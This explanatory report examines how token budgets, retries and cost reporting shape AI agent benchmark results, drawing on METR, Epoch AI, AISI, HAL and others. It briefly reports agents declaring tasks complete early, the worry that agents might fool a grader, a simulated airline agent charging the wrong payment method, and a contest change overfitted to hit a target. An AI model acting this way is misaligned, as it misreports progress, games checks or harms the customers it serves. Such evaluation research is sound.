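The most extreme example comes from software. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and check its work against a set of visible tests. About a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, so the agent can't simply memorise the right outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed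 one test out of 2,001, which Epoch AI treats as near-perfect. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per run, which is too little to have produced this result.

Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. AISI cites a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on the benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not. However, the original programs are public, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that did not, which suggests that memorisation wasn't the main factor.

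In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the models solved it only about half the time even with the largest budget. At that rate, a test with one run would miss the ability about half the time, and a test with five independent runs would miss it about 3% of the time.

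The curve is weak evidence about mathematics in general, because OpenAI drew it for a problem it already knew its model could solve. Hints, as well as extra compute, can bring out a hidden ability. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

### Many answers, and someone to check them

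Critics can fairly object to giving a run credit if any of its answers is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13 answers to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting, and a student who gave that many answers to one exam question would not expect full marks because one was right.

Telling the agent when it is wrong makes the test easier still, and a real user may not be able to do that. The effect varies by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

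McFadyen and colleagues reply that feedback is realistic for tasks that provide it in actual use, as when a program passes its tests, a computer verifies a proof, or a hacker sees whether a password worked. Their results also don't depend entirely on feedback. Without it, the larger budget still added 11.4 points on FrontierMath and 8.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Counting only the first or last answer lowered most scores, but not those on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to reach a correct answer and keep it. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best answer from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

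Another worry is that an agent with hundreds of attempts might eventually fool the grader. Humanity's Last Exam uses a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, as its judge. McFadyen and colleagues checked its grading against two stronger models and found that it had wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers and rejected 12% of the correct ones, so if anything it was too strict.

Counting only the best answer hides the fact that extra work can make results worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to estimate redshifts, which are used to measure the distance of galaxies. The score was *R*², where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. When the agents had little information about the task, a longer budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. When they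 knew more, a longer budget raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. A curve that keeps each run's best answer would show the improvement but not the decline. That may be acceptable for a safety test, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it isn't for someone choosing an assistant.

### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. The better choice depends on how the chance of success grows within a run. Suppose that a 1-million-token run solves a task 20% of the time and a 10-million-token run solves it 30% of the time. At least one of ten short runs then succeeds with probability

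1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 89%,

so the short runs are far better. If instead the task always needs about 3 million tokens of work, all ten short runs fail, and only the long run has a chance.

Agent tasks often resemble the second case. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range, so restarting a run can't replace letting it continue.

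McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare one run with ten, at the same total budget:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
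| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

(For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as correct if it scores above the median.)

Short runs do best on questions that need no tools. On the other benchmarks, each run needs enough tokens to make progress before extra runs help. The newest models gain the least from splitting the budget across runs, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs, although that result is again based on 12 tasks.

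Very long runs may still be wasteful. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and scored their solutions with Elo ratings, which come from chess and reflect how often one side beats the other. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to produce the best one. Those odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so each tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points. The agents kept improving throughout, but by the largest budgets every one of them was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that stage, using the extra tokens for new independent attempts would have improved the results more.

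The best policy is probably to run the model several times, each time for long enough to finish the work. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that in competitive programming, repeatedly checking and refining one solution beat generating many separate ones at every token budget, but doing both was better than either alone.

Using many short runs also requires a way to recognise the right answer among them. METR (2026) quotes a finding from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) that, without an automatic checker, the usual methods of choosing among samples stop improving after several hundred samples.

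Taking the best of several runs also makes models look more alike. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and ran each task three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 for average scores but 0.122 for the best of three. The average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90. This matters for safety evaluations because an attacker could run a cheap, erratic model several times and keep the best result.

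### Models that stop early

Raising the limit does not help when the model ends a run too soon. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents work through long office-style tasks with a limited number of tool calls. When a Gemini model gave an unsuccessful final answer, it had typically left 18% of its permitted calls unused on tasks in the 64,000-token band and 96% in the 1-million-token band. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 9% to 54%. On one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. The same model got substantially different results in the Codex harness, so the harness may partly explain the early stopping.

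*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested the effect of the budget limit directly. Its agents had to turn their own abilities into something cheap that could do the same job at scale, and 21 of 60 runs reached the limit. When the experimenters let such runs continue, some agents improved a lot, but the results generally still fell short of what the underlying model could do when simply asked. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early.

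An agent can leave part of its budget unused without having given up. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of a computing budget that a run used and its score, with the agent and model held fixed. But all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget had carried out the full 40 experiments, with methods that needed less computing. The correlation may also arise because an agent whose search is going well has a reason to continue.

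McFadyen and colleagues respond to every answer with a standard message telling the agent to keep working. This is a partial remedy, because it can't help an agent that has no new approaches to try.

### How large a budget is enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. If so, evaluators can raise the budget until that happens. METR calls this point a "practical plateau" and notes that the score there has no clear meaning if performance never levels off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra tokens still let the model complete new tasks.

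Irregular proposed another method, which uses the cost per success, or the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and eventually rises again as more money is spent on runs that won't succeed. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where it is lowest. But that budget is a poor guide to the most a model can do. Suppose 20 attempts at $10 each produce four successes, and 20 attempts at $40 each produce five. The cost per success rises from $50 to $160, but the larger budget reveals an additional success, which may be the one that worries a safety institute.

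Fewer and shorter runs can answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs of 1 million tokens each, while the full evaluation called for 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, over a thousand times as many in total. Jorgensen and colleagues still think evaluators need ever larger budgets, because it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

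Evaluators can also end hopeless runs sooner. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether they could still succeed, and stopped the run when the prediction was no. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. In a safety test, stopping early could miss the late successes AISI wants to see, since they may come from runs that looked hopeless for a long time.

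Even the most generous evaluators have to set limits. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on its MirrorCode leaderboard, which would have cut off the 19-day run. At Fable 5.2's price for stored text, just re-reading 10 billion tokens costs $2,000. The leaderboard requires 90 runs per model, so the bill could reach $180,000 if every run used its full allowance. Prices for a given level of performance are falling, but the longest tasks also need the most tokens. When each doubling of the budget adds the same few points, as in AISI's hacking tests, each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

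## The case for reporting cost beside the score

If a leaderboard lists only scores, a developer can take first place by outspending everyone else, without having built a better system. Some researchers therefore propose that budgets be allowed to vary, but that evaluators publish what each score cost.

The best-known version of the argument is in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Asking a model the same question several times and taking a majority vote often raises accuracy. Retrying helps even more when the system can check its own answers. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Because anyone can raise a score this way, a higher score is weak evidence of a better design.

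Kapoor and colleagues then checked whether published agents did better than plain retrying. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests that the agent can run. Three published agents, called LDB, LATS and Reflexion, used elaborate methods to debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on mistakes. The researchers compared them with three simple strategies:

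- Retry: if the code fails the example tests, ask the model again, up to five times.
- Warming: do the same, but make the model's output a little more random each time.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best published agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a main result.

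Reporting cost matters even to researchers who don't care about money, because without it they may credit planning and reflection with gains that retrying would have produced. But HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help on harder software tasks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends comparing any new agent with direct calls to the model and with a single retry. The retry has to depend on a signal available in real use, such as a failed test. If the experimenter retries because the grader marked the answer wrong, the result leaves out the cost of detecting the error.

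### Drawing the frontier

An evaluator can compare systems on both cost and accuracy by plotting each one as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. A system here means a model with a particular harness and settings. One system dominates another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The systems that no other system dominates form the cost-accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier.

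Several of the same researchers applied this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which compared nine models in 21,730 runs and cost $40,000. The table shows seven of the 22 systems that Kapoor and colleagues tested on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct and Browser-Use are harnesses.

| Harness | Model | Score | Total cost | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | On the frontier |
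| Browser-Use | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | Dominated |
| SeeAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | Dominated |
| Browser-Use | GPT-5 | 32.0% | $736 | Dominated |
| SeeAct | o4-mini, low effort | 31.7% | $162 | Below the frontier |
| Browser-Use | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $9 | On the frontier |
| SeeAct | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | $5 | On the frontier |

GPT-5 in SeeAct scores two percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, at about a ninth of the cost. The difference in score could easily be chance, since the margin of error on 300 tasks is nearly 6 points, but the ninefold difference in cost is too large for chance to explain.

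Much of the difference in cost comes from the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 cost only $246 in SeeAct, and GPT-5 cost $736 in Browser-Use. When both models run in Browser-Use, Claude scores higher and GPT-5 costs less. The well-known comparison is therefore good evidence that costs vary enormously, but it doesn't help much in deciding which model to buy.

No single system in the table is both cheaper and better than the one in the o4-mini row, but a mix of two others is. A company that sent a random 95% of its tasks to GPT-5 in SeeAct and the other 5% to Gemini in Browser-Use would pay about $163 and solve about 41.6% of the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw straight lines between the best points and leave out any system below them. They also include a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can always use no agent.

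Mixing two systems makes sense for a company with thousands of similar tasks, but it doesn't help a safety institute, because a mixture can't solve a task that both systems fail.

The slope of the line shows how much further improvement costs. Going from the $5 system to the $9 one costs about $1.65 per extra percentage point, and going from the $9 system to GPT-5 costs about $12. A buyer can set a minimum score or a maximum cost and choose from the systems that meet it.

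### What the leaderboards found

HAL found little connection between a high price and a good result. The most expensive model reached the cost-accuracy frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark reached it.

A system can be on the frontier without performing well, because only a system that costs the same can dominate the cheapest one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on the frontier on seven benchmarks, including SciCode, where it solved one of the 65 problems at a total cost of 12 cents.

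Small differences between top scores can also matter too much. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $666 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122, and both were on the frontier of cost and accuracy. The gap is one question out of 165. If Opus had missed one more, it would have tied Sonnet at a higher cost and dropped off the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues ran most systems only once because of the cost, and they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web after estimating that it would cost about $20,000.

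They also found that a higher reasoning setting, which lets the model think longer before it replies, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so this result has little bearing on budgets of millions of tokens and need not conflict with AISI's finding that larger budgets help.

HAL has since grown, and Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 of its runs, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. However, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that by April 2026 HAL had paused tests of new models to work on reliability, and that most leaderboards still don't rank accuracy against cost. Ndzomga points out that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, for example, lacks HAL's detailed cost records.

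XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) does report costs. Its 108 tasks involve long, office-style computer work, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The table shows four of the results, each with a limit of 500 steps and the model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Tokens written per task |
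|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | 71,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | 37,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | 150,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | 224,000 |

Which model leads depends on the token budget. GPT-5.5 is ahead at about 37,000 tokens but levels off at 13% to 14%, and the two Claude models overtake it at larger budgets. GPT-5.5 uses fewer than 3,000 tokens per percentage point. Each point above GPT-5.5's plateau takes roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens.

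GPT-5.5 writes a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7 but costs only 24% less. For the price of GPT-5.5, a buyer could send 74% of tasks to Opus 4.7 and the rest to MiniMax, and complete about 14.7% of all tasks. At these settings, GPT-5.5 is therefore on the frontier in tokens but slightly below it in dollars. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 costs about $1.56 per task for each extra point, and switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 costs about $16.

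The ordering also depends on how the tasks are scored. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, GPT-5.5 gets 49.5% and Opus 4.7 gets 48.9%, so GPT-5.5 dominates. With only 108 tasks, none of these orderings is secure.

Newer systems have overtaken both sets of results. By July 2026, Steel.dev, a company that makes browser tools for agents, listed a top score of 97.0% on Online Mind2Web. It listed 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, though that figure may include partial credit. The entries show no costs, so a buyer can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from extra spending.

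ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, reports cost because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning settings, so readers can see how the model's score changes with spending. The score typically levels off as spending rises.

In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, the winning system solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, for $0.20 of computing per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also has a cost column. ARC Prize runs the systems itself on the semi-private puzzles of its first two tests, while entrants report their own scores on the public sets.

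Dollars are a rough measure of efficiency in ARC Prize's sense. If a company halves its prices, its model moves to a better position on the chart without becoming more intelligent.

### The cost of one success

A frontier still leaves the buyer to choose between its points. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy into the same measure that Irregular proposed for choosing budgets, the expected cost of one success:

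*v* = *C* ÷ *R*,

where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1 ÷ *R* attempts on average. A system that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $4. One that costs $0.30 and succeeds 5% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $6, so the cheaper attempts are the worse deal.

A developer can use retries to climb an ordinary leaderboard, but they leave the cost-of-pass unchanged. Suppose the $2 system may try up to three times and stops when it succeeds. Its success rate rises from 50% to 87.5% and its average cost from $2 to $3.50, so its cost-of-pass is still $4 ($3.50 ÷ 0.875). Erol and colleagues tried majority voting with three and four votes on six sets of questions, and it never lowered the best available cost-of-pass.

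Dividing cost by success rate assumes that retries are independent on each task. By this measure, MiniMax looks cheaper than Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, at $52 against $351, but it completed only about five of the 108 tasks. If it would complete the same five every time, retries would never complete the others. Erol and colleagues define cost-of-pass for a single problem, and it is infinite for a problem the model never solves. Dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average score hides these infinite costs.

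The buyer must also be able to recognise a correct answer. If a person has to check every attempt and each check costs $1, the costs in the example become

($2 + $1) ÷ 0.5 = $6 and ($0.30 + $1) ÷ 0.05 = $26.

Erol and colleagues show that cost per correct answer can be a very misleading measure when checking answers is treated as free. They had a small model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The guesser cost $0.00021 per correct answer, while the best real model cost $8.07, which includes paying an expert for the questions it couldn't solve. The guesser is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the answers. They suggest excluding such systems, asking each question several times with the options in a different order, or penalizing wrong answers.

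Penalties matter more for agents, because a failed attempt can do damage. In a HAL test of simulated airline customer service, a Claude Opus 4.1 agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another attempt would not undo the charge, and the token cost doesn't include it.

An average also leaves out risk. To be 95% sure of a success, a buyer needs $10 for five attempts with the first system and $17.70 for 59 attempts with the second. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with the same cost-of-pass can carry very different risks.

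### Changing prices and different payers

The main practical objection to reporting dollars is that prices change. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. At the lower price, o3 scored 38.8% on HAL's version of AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, for $15.15. GPT-5 scored 35.2% for $41.69, so it was worse on both score and cost. At o3's original price, the same run would have cost about $76, and GPT-5 would have been on the frontier of score and cost, even though neither model would have behaved differently.

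Measuring cost in tokens instead of dollars can also change the result. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of score against tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when cost was measured in dollars.

Ignoring discounts can also make reported costs wrong. One of HAL's harnesses, SWE-Agent, uses caching, but Kapoor and colleagues priced every token at the full rate. On a set of 50 software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at low effort both scored 54% in this harness, at listed costs of $1,790 and $259. Even if caching saved 80% for Opus and nothing for o4-mini, Opus would still cost more, at $358. But when listed costs are closer, counting the discounts could easily change which model is cheaper.

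List prices are also a poor guide to what a developer pays to run its model. A large company may have lower computing costs than a small one, and the list price can include a profit or a subsidy. For a model that anyone can download, the price depends on which company hosts it. A criminal group that runs such a model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity, so its costs may be very different from those on a leaderboard.

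In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure of cost depends on the purpose. Researchers comparing methods should avoid dollar costs, because they want measurements that stay the same over time and don't favour companies with cheap computing. Someone choosing a product should use dollars, because price cuts change what they would pay. Substitutes for dollar costs can mislead buyers. For example, Mistral once compared models by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) used at each step. On that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for it.

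Even an accurate dollar figure may not match what a user would pay. NovelQA, a test of whether models can answer questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the whole book with looking up only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Looking up passages cost half as much in NovelQA's format. It cost less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time, as most would, because the other method had to process the whole book again for every question.

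The cost per run also leaves out the cost of building the agent. Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts for a question-answering agent and cut its running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search only after about 1,350 tasks. A popular product would soon pass that number, but many users will never run that many tasks.

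Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of tokens read and written, so that anyone can recalculate the cost. They built a simple web page that does the calculation. HAL also publishes its full logs.

The bill for the same tokens depends heavily on caching, so input and output token counts are no longer enough. Evaluators need to report separate token counts for uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output. They should also name the hosting company and the date.

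Recalculating costs at new prices doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different budget. HAL stopped the Browser-Use agent after 20 steps on AssistantBench, so the published costs and scores apply only under that limit. If prices fell by 80%, a user might let the agent run five times as long, but the old logs end at step 20. Evaluators who want their results to stay useful after a price cut therefore need to test larger budgets than most users can currently afford and publish the scores across the full range of token budgets.

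## The case for giving people and models the same budget

A chart of cost against score can include people as well as models. An engineer's week of work has a price and a result, just as an agent's run does, and the same engineer would have produced less in an afternoon. So claiming that a model is "better than a human" means little without stating the budget each was given.

METR has developed this view furthest. Its *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) points out that METR's own time horizon doesn't fully specify the tokens, experiments or clock time that the person or the agent may use. This matters little if the agent stops improving long before its cost reaches a person's wages, but it becomes important if the agent is still improving at that level of spending.

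### RE-Bench and the change of leader

The pattern behind this argument appeared in RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, the tasks include speeding up low-level code that runs on graphics processors, repairing a corrupted model and training a language model to answer questions better. Each task's score rises with partial progress, so an evaluator can track the scores of both people and models as their budgets grow.

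Agents did better than the human experts at small budgets and worse at large ones. Over eight hours, the leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of professional machine-learning researchers. Whether AI appeared to have overtaken researchers therefore depended on the budget. METR reports the same pattern in PaperBench.

*WeirdML time horizons* notes that the human experts in RE-Bench could use language models. That probably made a modest difference in 2024, but with today's models, the same rule would make the human curve a measure of people and AI working together.

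The agents' results are also out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at the abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

METR uses an "apple-picking" model to explain why an agent might beat a person at a budget of $1,000 but lose at $10,000. In this model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. The first run finds most of them and later runs add little, so ten $1,000 runs give much less than ten times the gain of one. The model also predicts that an agent's advantage depends on how much other agents have already worked on the problem, not on how much people have.

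### Measures based on two score curves

METR has also published a taxonomy of the ways to compare an agent with a person once both score curves are known. An invented task shows how they differ:

| Spending | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 0 |
| $100 | 40 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 45 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 47 | 70 |

*A*(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x*, and *H*(*x*) is the person's. *A*⁻¹(*s*) and *H*⁻¹(*s*) are the least each must spend to reach a score of *s*.

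| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | *A*(*x*), beside *H*(*x*) | 40 against 10 at $100; 47 against 70 at $10,000 |
| Spending at fixed score | *A*⁻¹(*s*), beside *H*⁻¹(*s*) | $100 against $1,000 for a score of 40 |
| Human-equivalent spending | *H*⁻¹(*A*(*x*)) | $1,000, if the agent spends $100 |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest *x* with *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*) | about $1,500 |
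| Human-relative cost | *H*⁻¹(*s*) ÷ *A*⁻¹(*s*) | 10 for a score of 40 |

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross. We can find it by joining the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, using *u* = log₁₀(*x* ÷ 1,000) for a budget of *x* dollars. Between $1,000 and $10,000, the agent scores 45 + 2*u* and the person scores 40 + 30*u*. The scores are equal when *u* is about 0.18, which is a budget of about $1,500. The agent does better work than the person below that budget and worse work above it.

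Ordinary benchmark scores measure performance at a fixed budget. METR accepts that this is fine when performance barely changes with spending, since almost any reasonable budget then gives the same answer. When performance rises steeply with spending, the choice of budget determines whether people or models score higher, as it does here.

The agent's human-equivalent spending, which is what a person would need to spend to reach the same score, grows much more slowly than its budget. It is $1,000 when the agent spends $100, and only about $1,700 when the agent spends $10,000 and scores 47.

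Human-relative cost is the easiest of these to misread, because it changes with the chosen score. The agent is ten times cheaper for a score of 40, but only about 1.5 times cheaper for 45. For 47 it costs almost six times as much as a person. (Turning the fraction upside down gives the cost ratio, the agent's cost divided by the person's, which is 0.1 for a score of 40.)

Nor is the expenditure horizon the amount that a sensible manager would spend on the agent. The money saved by using the agent up to a budget of *x* is

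*H*⁻¹(*A*(*x*)) − *x*.

In the example, the saving is greatest at about $185, when the agent has done $1,110 worth of human work and saved roughly $920. After that, each extra dollar buys more progress from a person, so the manager should switch to one then, well before the curves cross at $1,500. This assumes the person can build on the agent's work as easily as on a colleague's. METR says this saving reflects economic value somewhat better than the horizon, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

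The best budget depends on what a better score is worth. If each point is worth $10, the agent's work on a $100 budget is worth $300 more than it costs, while the person's work on the same budget only breaks even. If each point is worth $1,000, the person's work on a $10,000 budget is worth $60,000 more than it costs, while the agent's work is never worth more than $44,000 above its cost. Two companies could therefore look at the same two curves and correctly choose different workers, for example if one is tidying up a spreadsheet and the other is training a frontier model.

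### Thresholds set in hours of human work

AI companies use a simpler comparison in their system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that they publish with new models. According to METR, the card for Claude Opus 5 lists AI research tasks, each with a score that a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A model passes if it beats that score.

In the invented example, a person paid $125 an hour scores 40 after 8 hours, costing $1,000, and about 61 after 40 hours, costing $5,000. The agent matches the 8-hour score for $100 but doesn't reach the 40-hour score at any budget tested. A pass-or-fail result is easy to understand and requires measuring people's scores at only one time limit, which saves a lot of paid work. But an agent that scored 60 would fail the 40-hour threshold just as one that scored 47 does. METR argues that continuous scores can therefore tell models apart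 with fewer runs.

The threshold sets a budget only for the human. Forty hours of human work at $150 an hour costs $6,000, but an agent that beat the resulting score would pass whether it spent $50 or $20,000. A company that wants to know whether AI could speed up its research also needs to know how much the agent cost to run.

A pass also covers only tasks where the goal is to improve a numerical score, and research involves much other work. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers in capability.

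### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The hardware (eight H100 graphics processors) and the required accuracy are fixed, but contestants may change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

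The contest suits this purpose because progress has been steady and a new record is fairly cheap to check. It also has some connection with industrial research. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a training method from the third record (METR, 2026). Since people have already worked hard on the problem, an agent can't score well just by applying textbook techniques.

Nobody had recorded how long the contestants worked, so METR had to estimate the human curve:

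1. Two of the most active contestants recalled how long they had spent on six records. The total was 142 hours for a combined 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion behind each record and estimated the hours of work. Its average came to 10 hours per 1%.
3. On the six records with both estimates, Opus's total was too low by 37%. METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 to correct for this, which gave about 16 hours per 1%.
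4. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The cost of a 1% speedup seems to have stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

This is a weak basis. The correction of 1.58 has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone puts the cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. For one record, the contestant reported 40 hours and Opus estimated 7. The figure also leaves out general thinking. One contestant, who had 18 records, mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported for the records themselves.

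For the agents' curves, METR gave six models one long run each, starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. The harness prompted agents to continue if they tried to stop early. Training times vary by chance, so METR later reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

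All the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly what one or two human records add. METR estimates the total human effort on the contest at $250,000, so it concludes that agents working alone had made little difference.

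The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking of the models is "roughly preserved", but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row. Going from the first row to the second multiplies the assumption by 2.5 and Opus's horizon by 27. The $14,400 figure is larger than the $10,000 limit on a run, so it must depend on an assumption about what Opus would have done with more money. The measured speedups of 1% and 1.5% are much more reliable than the horizons.

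Between 70% and 90% of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks they would have cost far less with a better harness. The contestants didn't need so much hardware. One had spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, mostly using one processor at a time. METR ignored such costs.

A cheaper harness would hardly change the horizon, but it would change human-relative cost a lot. Getting Opus's 1.5% improvement from a person would cost $3,750, so the horizon can't exceed that unless Opus finds further improvements, even if the agent works for free. If Opus needed the full $10,000 to reach 1.5%, its human-relative cost was 0.375, meaning it was much more expensive than a person. A harness that cut the bill to a quarter would raise that figure to 1.5, making Opus clearly cheaper than a person.

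Some of the speedup also came from low-quality changes. The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or $2,250 and $1,250 of human work at METR's rate. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target, which is too closely fitted to this contest to be useful. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

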